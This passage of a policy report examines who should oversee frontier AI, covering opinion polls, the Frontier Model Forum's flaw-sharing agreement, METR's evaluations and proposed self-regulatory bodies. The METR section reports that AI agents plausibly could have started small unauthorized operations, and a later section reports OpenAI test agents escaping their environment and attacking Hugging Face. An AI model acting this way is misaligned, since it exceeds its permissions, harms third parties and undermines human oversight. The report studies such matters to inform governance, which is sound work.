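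Other polls gave people different choices. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, just before the government's order against Anthropic. The institute asked whether the federal government or the companies themselves should set safety standards and evaluate companies against them. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults a week later, while the controls on Anthropic's models were in force. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI.

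| Question | Government | Companies | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should test AI before release? (Gallup) | 48% | 37% (each company) | 72% |
| Who should write the rules? (Gallup) | 54% | 53% together; 16% each on its own | — |
| Who should set standards and check compliance? (AIPI) | 62% | 24% | Not offered |
| Who should have the final say in safety disputes? (Verasight) | 49% | 16% | Not offered |
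| Who should oversee AI? (Fox News) | 26% states; 24% Congress; 11% president | 28% | — |

The options a poll offers affect which one comes first. The tech industry led the Fox News poll because supporters of government oversight had to choose among three parts of government. Those three together received 61 percent, almost the same as the federal government received in AIPI's poll. Leaving out independent experts can also make government look like the public's first choice when many people would prefer someone else.

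Pollsters also find support for independent experts when they ask about them separately. Verasight found that 89 percent of adults supported requiring third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found 86 percent support for making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

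The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted for the institute, an advocacy group. Respondents' top choices to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, with AI companies fourth. But respondents who knew least about what AI can do ranked the companies first.

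None of these questions specified who would pay the independent experts, choose them or have the power to dismiss them. Gujarat's ordinary auditors were also independent in the sense that they worked for separate, state-certified firms. Respondents who support independent testing may be imagining something closer to Gujarat's reformed arrangement than to an evaluator that needs a developer's permission to work.

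### Trust and the power to demand answers

Trusting an organization means expecting it to do its job well, which is different from being able to question or punish it. Americans often want the government to have power over AI companies even though they doubt it will use that power well.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February. Asked how much confidence they had in the government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", 67 percent answered "not too much" or "none", and 59 percent gave those answers about companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that people trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly more than they trusted the federal government to, though on balance they distrusted both.

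Yet 80 percent of Verasight's respondents would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, only 30 percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they did not know enough to have an opinion. People may prefer to give power to a government they distrust because they can vote it out, but the polls included no question about their reasons.

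Confidence in government also depends on who is in office. The table shows the share of each party's supporters, including independents who lean toward it, with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The figures are from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

| | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
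| Democrats | 54% | 74% |

The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. A government custodian could therefore lose the trust of millions of people after an election even if its staff and methods stayed the same. That loss of trust would matter most when the custodian had to warn the public. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of adults trust information from government agencies.

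A private custodian might keep its reputation through a change of president, but that would not make it answerable to the public.

Gallup's results are somewhat encouraging for supporters of an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO), since about half of adults wanted companies to write shared rules and about half wanted the government to write them. An SRO under a supervising agency would combine the two approaches. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) instead cites 80 percent support for government regulation of AI safety even if it slows progress. That figure matches a Gallup question about whether the government should maintain safety rules, which did not cover whether an industry body should write them.

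Verasight's results suggest that people would be suspicious of a private regulator. When asked about the rules AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43 percent of adults said the rules were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 percent said they were mainly designed to protect the public. A survey experiment could test whether government supervision would reduce that suspicion. Researchers would describe the same private regulator to all respondents but tell only a randomly chosen half that a government agency could overrule it.

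## What existing AI custodians do and to whom they answer

The Frontier Model Forum and METR both hold safety data from several competing developers. The developers fund and run the Forum, while METR takes no money from them. Neither organization has legal power over an AI company, so each has to agree with the companies on what it may learn and whom it may tell.

### The Forum's sharing agreement

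The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At its launch in July 2023, it received a mandate to build a secure way for companies, governments and others to exchange information about AI risks. It began modestly. After Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped alert researchers at the other firms. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement covering three categories of information:

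- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or "data poisoning", in which someone plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or tamper with it, and the people behind them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting without human direction

The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses of this information, all limited to safety and security, including testing members' models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and repairing members' own systems. If Google told Meta about a prompt that extracts advice on growing a pathogen, Meta could train its own model to resist the prompt, but it could not advertise the weakness of Google's model. The brief does not mention anyone who checks that members keep to these uses.

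Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged information about security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for biology and computer security requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous ends. It says that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but has not published how many flaws members reported or fixed. A yearly count would give attackers little help and would let outsiders see whether members use the system at all.

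According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of its members sit on its operating board, and members' fees pay for its work. An earlier version of the page said a global advisory board, including people from universities and civil society, would also inform the work, but the current version no longer mentions one. The social media companies' counterterrorism forum at least has a committee of outsiders who can question it, though not overrule it.

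Antitrust law is one of the few outside limits on the Forum, because competitors who meet to discuss security flaws could also discuss prices or release dates. Lawyers for the members helped define what the agreement covers. In June, the Forum's executive director asked a House subcommittee for clearer guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export-control law (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Clearer rules could help members share more information about flaws, but a broad exemption would remove a check that does not depend on the members' consent.

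Meserole also told the subcommittee that the hacking skills of recent models had followed a predictable trend, but that policymakers' awareness of it had been "relatively low". This reflects poorly on both the Forum and the policymakers. The Forum's mandate included governments from the start, but nearly three years later only member firms could take part in its confidential exchange. The Forum does publish general research, and many developers have their own voluntary channels to the government. The Forum plans to admit other frontier developers first and is still exploring what to share with officials.

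### Sharing a flaw without reporting it

The Forum advises that taking part in an information-sharing scheme should not trigger a duty to report to regulators. It reasons that a company will disclose less to its peers if each disclosure might start an investigation. Airline pilots filed thousands of reports under a program that protected them from discipline, which suggests that this concern is reasonable.

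However, sharing could leave existing duties unchanged and create no new ones. If a developer discovers a jailbreak in testing and tells the other members, that alone need not oblige it to tell the state. But if someone then used the jailbreak to attack a hospital, the developer should have to report the attack under any law that covers it, even if the Forum already knew about the flaw. This is compatible with the Forum's brief, which reserves formal reporting for events that cross a defined threshold and recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and early warnings.

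The Forum wants the companies that must report to have a say in setting the reporting threshold. If the threshold is high, officials would learn about disasters, but most of the warnings would stay with the Forum. The danger near Washington's airport was visible only to someone who added up many minor events. Regular statistical summaries could give officials a similar overall view of AI near misses without exposing each company that admitted one.

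### Whether action against copying was a safety use

In April 2026 the Forum took on a task in which its members had an obvious commercial interest. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a national security think tank, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced plans to share information through the Forum about Chinese attempts to copy their models by distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The technique has many legitimate uses, but the companies object when rivals use it on an industrial scale and against their terms of service.

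Meserole argues that distillation is a safety risk because a student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the developer releases the student openly, anyone can run it, and no company could cut off a user who was planning a cyberattack. But FDD also calls distillation a significant business risk, because many of the leading Chinese models that companies accuse of copying are free or cheaper than American ones.

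The cooperation probably served both safety and the members' revenue. That is awkward under an agreement that permits only safety uses, but a measure that protects revenue can still improve safety. One way to separate the two is to look at what a rival is copying. If a rival had extracted only the ability to summarize contracts, blocking it would protect the members' sales and do little for safety. Blocking a rival that was extracting hacking skills would be a safety use even though it also protected sales. Outsiders do not know which kinds of copying members have told one another about.

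Joint action could also harm smaller competitors. If members exchanged lists of suspicious accounts, a legitimate start-up that sent unusually many queries might lose access to several companies' models at once without learning who had accused it. The shared database of terrorist content created a similar problem for people whose posts disappeared from many websites. There is no public evidence that the Forum's members have cut off a start-up this way.

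In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed its own channel, an AI information-sharing center under the Department of Homeland Security, but by February 2026 a senior official could give no timeline for it. Meanwhile, FDD notes, the companies had to rely on a 2014 statement from the two federal antitrust agencies. It described cooperation on computer security as unlikely to break the law, with an exception for information that reveals business details or affects prices. Evidence of distillation can include a lot of customer data, so it may fall within that exception.

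### How METR's pilot worked

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its early tests of unreleased models were informal. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an older statement that METR did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments of access from developers. Some companies could also review METR's reports and decide whether to approve them.

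It got better terms in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR assessed whether agents working inside those companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The process had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited text of their reasoning. It also supplied nonpublic information on how it used and monitored AI.
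2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its nonpublic information METR could publish. It could have the rest removed or made anonymous.
4. METR wrote a public report covering all four companies. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to comments, but it did not need their approval.

The companies could withhold their own secrets but could not veto METR's conclusions. METR published the unwelcome conclusion that the agents plausibly could have started small unauthorized operations, though not ones that would have been very hard to stop.

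However, a company could leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved its information for publication, so it could read its private report before deciding. Suppose ten companies join such a program and three have serious problems. If two of those three leave after reading their reports, the public sees serious problems at one company in eight, or 12.5 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent. METR would know the true rate but could not reveal it without breaking its promise.

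Readers also had to trust METR about redactions. METR said that companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. METR itself decided what was important, and the report did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details.

METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It said that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

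METR's admission is good evidence that depending on companies for access affects what an evaluator publishes, because METR had little to gain from making it. METR says the effect was small and stands by its conclusions, but only METR and the companies have seen what was left out. The most important omission may be the comparisons between companies, since customers and legislators would want to know which company had the weakest precautions. METR's readers got no ranking like the one nuclear executives see of their plants in closed meetings.

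METR has been more open about revisions elsewhere. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of Anthropic's risk report and an update that anticipated changes to the company's text. An appendix to each explained the review process and how the versions differed. Readers could therefore see how METR's opinion had changed, which they could not do for the private reports in the pilot.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the pilot in late 2026. On December 5, its home page listed a new assessment of Anthropic alone, but no second report covering several companies.

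### What METR's staff may say

METR sorts information into six levels under a confidentiality policy it described publicly in February 2026. Only the researchers who work on a nonpublic model may know which company made it and what it can do. Even they refer to it by a random animal codename, such as "playful-panda". New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and staff keep a log of slips and near misses.

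The rules also restrict general remarks. Employees may criticize a company's published safety policy, but must base comments about companies on public information. Except in official statements, METR asks them not to say, for instance, that no company has a model close to a certain ability, because someone who knew about an unreleased model could reveal it by what they did or did not deny. METR also lists bets on public prediction markets as a way to leak secrets by accident.

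These precautions give companies a reason to grant METR access, and they are necessary. According to its *Updates*, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

The rules are less helpful to outsiders who are in danger. If METR's testers found that an unreleased model could break into a power grid, they would need to know whether they could warn the grid's operator against the developer's wishes. METR's public description does not cover this, but METR has published only excerpts of the full policy, which contains guidance on unusual cases. Publishing a rule for emergencies would not expose any company's secrets, and it would give the public a standard for judging METR if it stayed silent about a danger.

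### Access after something has gone wrong

An investigation in August 2026 shows how much a company can still control. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, to write an independent report on part of the incident.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, describes the terms of the investigation into the attack. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited them to the attack itself and excluded the agents' earlier escape and what happened after the company discovered the attack. They could not use the internal model most responsible for the attack, and OpenAI had not preserved about 10 percent of the logs of the agents' activity. Kahn concludes that a regulator should be able to compel companies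 to cooperate and hand over evidence.

The limits on time and scope may have had practical reasons, such as security or the need to publish quickly. But the company under investigation chose which questions the outsiders could examine. The National Transportation Safety Board could investigate the Potomac collision without the FAA's permission, although even it needed approval for one confidential database.

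According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. Companies can decline unless a law requires them to allow this.

### The same questions for both bodies

The table compares the two organizations as they operated in late 2026.

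| Question | Frontier Model Forum | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand an explanation? | Its members, through the operating board; Congress, if it holds a hearing or issues a subpoena | Its board and donors; companies, about how it uses their data; Congress, on the same terms |
| Who can see the raw data? | Member firms, and Forum staff who work with shared material | The company concerned, and METR staff assigned to the work |
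| Who can punish it? | Members, by leaving or withholding fees; antitrust authorities | Companies, by refusing access or suing over a leak; donors, by giving elsewhere |
| Who can replace the leadership? | The members' representatives | METR's own board |
| What happens if it is wrong? | Members may notice, but outsiders probably will not | Other researchers can test released models; for internal ones, usually only the company can object |
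| What happens if it is silent? | Usually nothing, unless someone leaks or the flaw causes visible harm | Usually nothing, for the same reasons |

Voters have no direct role in holding either organization accountable, but elected officials have some. Meserole testified to the House in June, and METR's president gave written testimony to the Senate in September, though both organizations could choose what information to volunteer.

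The two organizations differ most in what a developer can do when it is criticized. A developer helps choose the Forum's leadership, but with METR it can only end the relationship. METR would still have other developers to work with, and it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August. If all the leading developers withdrew, however, METR would have plenty of money but no unreleased models to examine.

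Government testers do not always disclose more than private ones. In June, officials told CAISI, the federal testing unit, to pause publishing its findings. METR published a summary of its own test of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day OpenAI limited the model's release at the government's request. The public benefited that month from METR being private, even though METR had depended on OpenAI for early access.

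### Do evaluators lend companies credibility?

Some critics within the AI safety movement think private evaluators benefit AI companies more than the public. A developer can point to outside testing as proof that it acts responsibly while choosing the tester, the schedule and the terms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". OpenAI may have deserved the ranking, but such rankings give companies a reason to invite evaluators even if they don't give them enough access to find much.

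Critics also say that evaluators shift the burden of proof. In medicine, a manufacturer must show that a new drug is safe before selling it. When a nonprofit searches a model for dangers and finds none, people may conclude that the model is safe, even though the testers may simply have had too little time. The critics add that evaluators and developers hire from the same small community, so an evaluator's staff may be reluctant to offend former colleagues or future employers.

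Defenders of the evaluators reply that lawmakers can more easily require outside testing if competent testers already exist. In finance, too, staff move between companies and their overseers because few people understand the work. Without METR's pilot, the public would have had only the companies' own descriptions of their internal agents. These are good reasons to want evaluators, but they do not justify letting a company withdraw without public notice.

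Payment creates less of a conflict of interest for METR than for many auditors. METR relies on donations, refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers and has a contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise cost it a significant amount. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from Apollo Research, another private evaluator, argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. Such payment could support more evaluators, but if the company being tested chose whom to pay, it would bring back the conflict of interest that made ordinary auditors in Gujarat unreliable.

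METR meets only part of the Gujarat standard. It receives no income from the companies it assesses, but they still decide whether to give it access, and nobody routinely repeats its confidential tests. Donors can therefore protect an evaluator from financial pressure while leaving it dependent on companies for access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more complete design. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving to or from industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and its board would receive the full report even if the public saw a shortened one. Each finding would lapse once its main assumptions stopped being true, which might happen when the company changed the model.

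Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which requires more nonpublic information and an examination of the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Publishing the grade would help keep a quick test from earning as much credit as a deep one.

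They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. METR now has no outside body that can examine its work and punish it for bad work, and this proposal would create one. Several contributors work for METR or Apollo, which would gain business if audits became common, but the proposal would also place limits on both organizations.

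The design would reduce dependence on companies for access only if they could not easily refuse an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest using government purchasing rules and insurance to pressure them. A developer that wanted a defense contract might accept an audit it would otherwise decline, but one that did not need government customers could still refuse.

### Which failure fits each body

The Forum comes closest to capture, although its members did not have to take it over because they have controlled it from the start. It has no power to order repairs. Nobody has shown that it hid a dangerous flaw, but little in its structure would stop all six members from staying silent about one. Their cooperation against copying shows that the Forum can readily take up a problem that also threatens their profits.

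METR is better described as weak, since nobody has to act on its findings and companies can limit what it sees. It also shows some signs of capture; for example, it left out some unflattering claims. These signs seem modest compared with the NASD's efforts to discredit research on its market makers, because METR told readers about the pressure it was under.

There is no sign that government officials direct either METR or the Forum, although METR receives some money from the British and European authorities and the Forum hopes to share more with governments.

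Neither custodian dominates AI developers, mainly because the companies can leave. Other people also have alternatives to the custodians, since officials can ask a developer for its results directly and the developer keeps its own copy of whatever it shares. However, both custodians have wide discretion over what to pass on, which could matter much more if those alternatives disappeared.

Official reliance on the Forum's judgments could bring that about. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported in November that the Forum had proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, similar to the one security teams use for ordinary software flaws. Scores depend on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easily people can use it. A common scale would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak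 was. But if a regulator ordered models off the market only above a certain score, the developers' own association would be setting the test for when the government may act against them. Credit ratings gained much of their power when regulators wrote them into the rules in this way.

Three of the Forum's members may also create a stronger body alongside it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that they hope to launch a standards organization by early 2027, without government oversight. If customers and insurers came to require its approval, smaller developers would find it hard to stay out.

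METR would move toward dominance if a law, or insurers acting together, required its approval for a release and few other evaluators could do the work. A supervising agency would limit that power if it could read the full results, hear appeals and send a second team to repeat a test, and if it had its own engineers who could understand the results.

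## Laws and proposals of 2026 that would give private bodies a public role

In September 2026 California gave private AI auditors official status, and by then several people had proposed a national body with much greater powers over developers. These texts show what their authors intended but not how a custodian would behave, because the national body still did not exist in early December and California has until 2028 to set up much of its system.

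### Proposals for a national self-regulator

Thomas published the first version of his proposal in April. Congress would require every AI company above a certain size to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO), and a new agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as that SRO. In his example, a model scores above a set limit on the Forum's test for biological risk, and its developer would have to submit the results of further tests before release. If the developer released the model without doing so, the Forum could suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law.

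In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI policy. Google adopted FINRA's structure and called its version a "FARO", according to Thomas. Google wanted the rules to cover foreign models too. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed on July 14 with his own plan for a standards body. Kahn (2026) explains in *A FINRA for AI?* that developers would fund the body and voluntarily submit their models for testing about 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them a condition of distributing a model in the United States. Federal agencies and laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

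Three days later Bloomberg reported, in a story reprinted by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. It would let Wall Street firms and AI developers play a larger part in setting safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet done so.

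| | Thomas, April | Thomas, July | Hassabis, July | Treasury plan, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Write binding rules, suspend models, impose fines | Write binding rules, examine developers, impose lighter penalties | Test models, voluntarily at first | Vet models; details unclear |
| Data access | Results of required tests | Developers' practices from training data to monitoring after release | Models that developers submit | Unclear |
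| Board | One seat per firm, plus independent directors | Elected industry governors and an independent majority | Independent experts, open-source representatives and presumably developers | Not reported |
| Funding | Developers' fees | Levy on suppliers of computing power | Leading developers | Unclear |
| Supervisor | New agency | Agency built from CAISI | Federal government | SEC, in an unclear role |
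| Appeals | Agency has the final say | SRO board, then supervisor, then federal court | Not reported | Not reported |

Thomas noted in July that the other proposals did not explain who would check compliance, or what would happen if a developer disputed or ignored a result. Those details determine who can question or overrule the body, so "a FINRA for AI" could describe anything from a testing club to a regulator that takes products off the market.

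### What changed between April and July

The July version of Thomas's design gives individual developers less control. They would jointly elect a limited number of governors instead of holding one seat each, and independent governors would outnumber those the developers elect by two or three. Companies that supply computing power would fund the SRO through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers, and Congress would set upper and lower limits on the levy. A developer could not cut the SRO's funding by leaving, as a member of the Forum can. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power and also develop frontier models, so some of the firms the SRO examines would still be among those paying it the most.

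Access would no longer depend on a developer's goodwill. Examiners could audit a company's practices at every stage, and even models meant only for internal use would have to pass safety tests. At first, membership would cover anyone with a model trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold only a handful of models on the market had reached. The supervisor would update the threshold because existing members would have an incentive to set it in their own favor.

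The supervisor could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate. Thomas, the design's main advocate, expects that without such pressure the SRO would serve its own interests best by writing one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stopping. The design therefore depends on a competent supervisor. He would build the supervisor around CAISI, but that office had trouble keeping a leader in 2026. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice because he had once worked for Anthropic.

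The method for choosing independent governors has a weakness too. A candidate would need majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the sitting independent governors. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects. On a board with five industry governors and eight independent ones, three industry governors could block a candidate whom all eight independents wanted. The supervisor could veto a candidate but not install one, so a persistent critic of the developers would have little chance of a seat.

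His plan for safety staff may do more to reveal bad news. Each developer would name safety officers, who would form a cross-company committee with direct access to the SRO's board. The SRO could license the officers, and they would keep their licenses when they changed jobs. An officer who feared for her job would therefore have a professional standing that her employer could not take away.

### Congress and the White House after July

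By September, accounts of the Treasury plan differed. Gadinis described a body that would report to a Treasury official, not to the SEC. The choice of overseer may affect the expertise behind the oversight, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss the head of either agency.

The Senate's proposals relied more directly on government. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that included federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

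President Trump chose a weaker instrument, an accord that was only morally binding. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that it let the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. On December 2, in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) were still urging Congress to create an expert public agency. They borrow the programming term "technical debt", the growing burden of building on hasty fixes. They argue that the government runs up a similar debt when it governs new technology with laws written for other purposes and industries.

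Thomas would accept one such fix in the meantime. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust liability. The group would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and agencies could then buy AI only from companies that followed them. He writes that developers that took part would gain an advantage in setting norms that were likely to last. A private body could therefore acquire real influence before Congress had decided who should be able to question it.

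### California's two laws

On September 9 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 adds a higher status, "independent verification organization", which the state's Government Operations Agency will give to bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods to measure them.

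CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the Legislature's summaries of the law and its earlier drafts. By January 1, 2028, the agency must act on selecting and regulating these organizations. It must also convene working groups to help identify standards, and report their findings to the Legislature. Each organization must report yearly to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency designated the first organization on its deadline, the first report would arrive in 2029 at the earliest.

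A yearly report to elected representatives is more than the Forum or METR is now required to give anyone. It would suit a review of how well auditors are working, but it would be too infrequent to warn about a model due for release next week.

According to its summary, the law places duties on the agency and the verification organizations but does not require developers to hire them. A separate state law already requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. A developer could invite a verification organization to check whether it had implemented its framework, but one that had neglected its framework could avoid the check by not asking for it. Thomas criticized the bill in April on these grounds, arguing that a voluntary system cannot stop competition from pushing companies to spend too little on safety.

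How an auditor would lose recognition is less certain, because the agency has yet to write most of the procedures. One draft would have required a proposed state commission to develop a way of deciding when to suspend or terminate an auditor's registration. Lawmakers later replaced the commission with the agency, and the summary of the final version refers more generally to regulating the organizations and developing "procedures and criteria". An auditor with official status would therefore answer to a public body, but it is not yet clear how serious a failure would have to be for it to lose that status.

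The original, much bolder version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified AI models and withdrawn certification from those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

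That presumption would have made a private certificate valuable to developers even if it gave no information about safety. Regulation once gave credit ratings a similar value, and developers, like bond issuers, could have picked the most generous certifier. The presumption does not appear in the summary of the final law. Without it, the organizations have less power to abuse, but developers have less reason to give them access.

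### Who should write the rules

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, a liberal think tank, allows that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could be one part of AI regulation. But Steele fears that lawmakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026), published by the same institute, is less accommodating. Wilkins argues that AI companies are using alarm about their own technology to ask for more room to regulate themselves, and she wants workers and civil society to have a place in the decisions.

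Thomas replies that entrenchment is a smaller danger in AI than in finance. A frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so compliance costs would deter few newcomers, and those they did deter could object during public comment. This is a fair answer about start-ups, but it does not address the possibility that all developers, large and small, would prefer weak rules. His interim plan would also let the first participants shape norms that outlast the plan.

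Twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders on September 16, asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and that audits be mandatory and independent. The signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute. They also wanted states to stay free to go further than Congress, which would leave a second set of elected officials able to act if a federal agency did nothing.

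The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because under Thomas's proposal every rule would need the supervisor's approval, and the supervisor could write its own rules if the SRO failed to. But Thomas observes that the SEC rarely uses its power to edit the rules of the bodies it supervises. If an AI supervisor were as restrained, the developers' draft would usually become law, so the signatories have good reason to care who writes it.

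Critics also doubt FINRA's enforcement. Kahn cites an analysis of its power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted". FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases and may lean toward investors, and a new process can start slowly, but FINRA had the power and the data to apply the label, and it had a supervisor.

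Thomas expects an AI SRO to do better, partly because developers want examiners to scrutinize their rivals. At the NASD, however, that motive produced selective enforcement. His other safeguards are stronger. The law would oblige the SRO to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could punish it for neglect or act against a developer directly. In April Thomas added that an AI SRO might have only a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 at FINRA, so officials could watch each one closely. He acknowledges that each member would also have far more influence over the SRO.

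Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, told Hassabis's supporters, in effect, that a voluntary start was acceptable only with a clear and precise plan for making the system mandatory. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the new body's standards.

### What a government-run alternative would disclose

In August ARI (2026) published a framework that would leave more of the power with the government. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports with the federal government on how far they had automated AI research and how much human oversight remained. They would have to report important changes within four business days. Private verifiers accredited by the government might one day help with examinations, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

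This design removes the worry that a private board might withhold a warning that would hurt its members. On its face, it is no more open than private custody, because the quarterly reports would be confidential. A citizen could request them under FOIA and sue over a refusal, as Protect Democracy did over the administration's testing framework, but might wait just as long. An official who ignored an alarming report would answer to the president, and the public might never learn that the report existed.

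Gadinis also notes that each of the main federal proposals gives final authority to an official the president can fire. In September, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. People who want government standards have no complete answer to a president who does not want any, except to leave the states free to write their own.

### Separating the money from the standards

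In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept that a body modeled on FINRA could work, but they concentrate on problems that brokerage regulation never had to solve. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised NIST on AI. Unlike FINRA's examiners, a body with early access to every frontier model would produce findings that are themselves national security assets, and it would be a prime target for foreign spies.

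They see a danger that such a body could be absorbed into the intelligence agencies as a subsidiary, without the protections that apply to those agencies. They propose settling the rules on secrecy before the first sensitive finding arrives. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would receive confidential findings, and cleared officials would hold the classified details of what a model can do. A small group inside the intelligence community could pass on information about threats to improve the tests, but it would not write the tests. They warn that officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits, and the secrecy around the federal testing framework in 2026 supports their warning.

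On money, Nguyen and colleagues think a public majority on the board is too weak a protection, because the conflicts of interest of public members can shift over time. They would divide the work into three parts and fund each separately:

- Writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested" would depend entirely on money from outside the industry.
- Building shared testing tools would be the developers' expense, perhaps through an existing engineering consortium such as MLCommons.
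- Testing the models would fall to institutions with a record of public service. They suggest pairing RAND, which has long done classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

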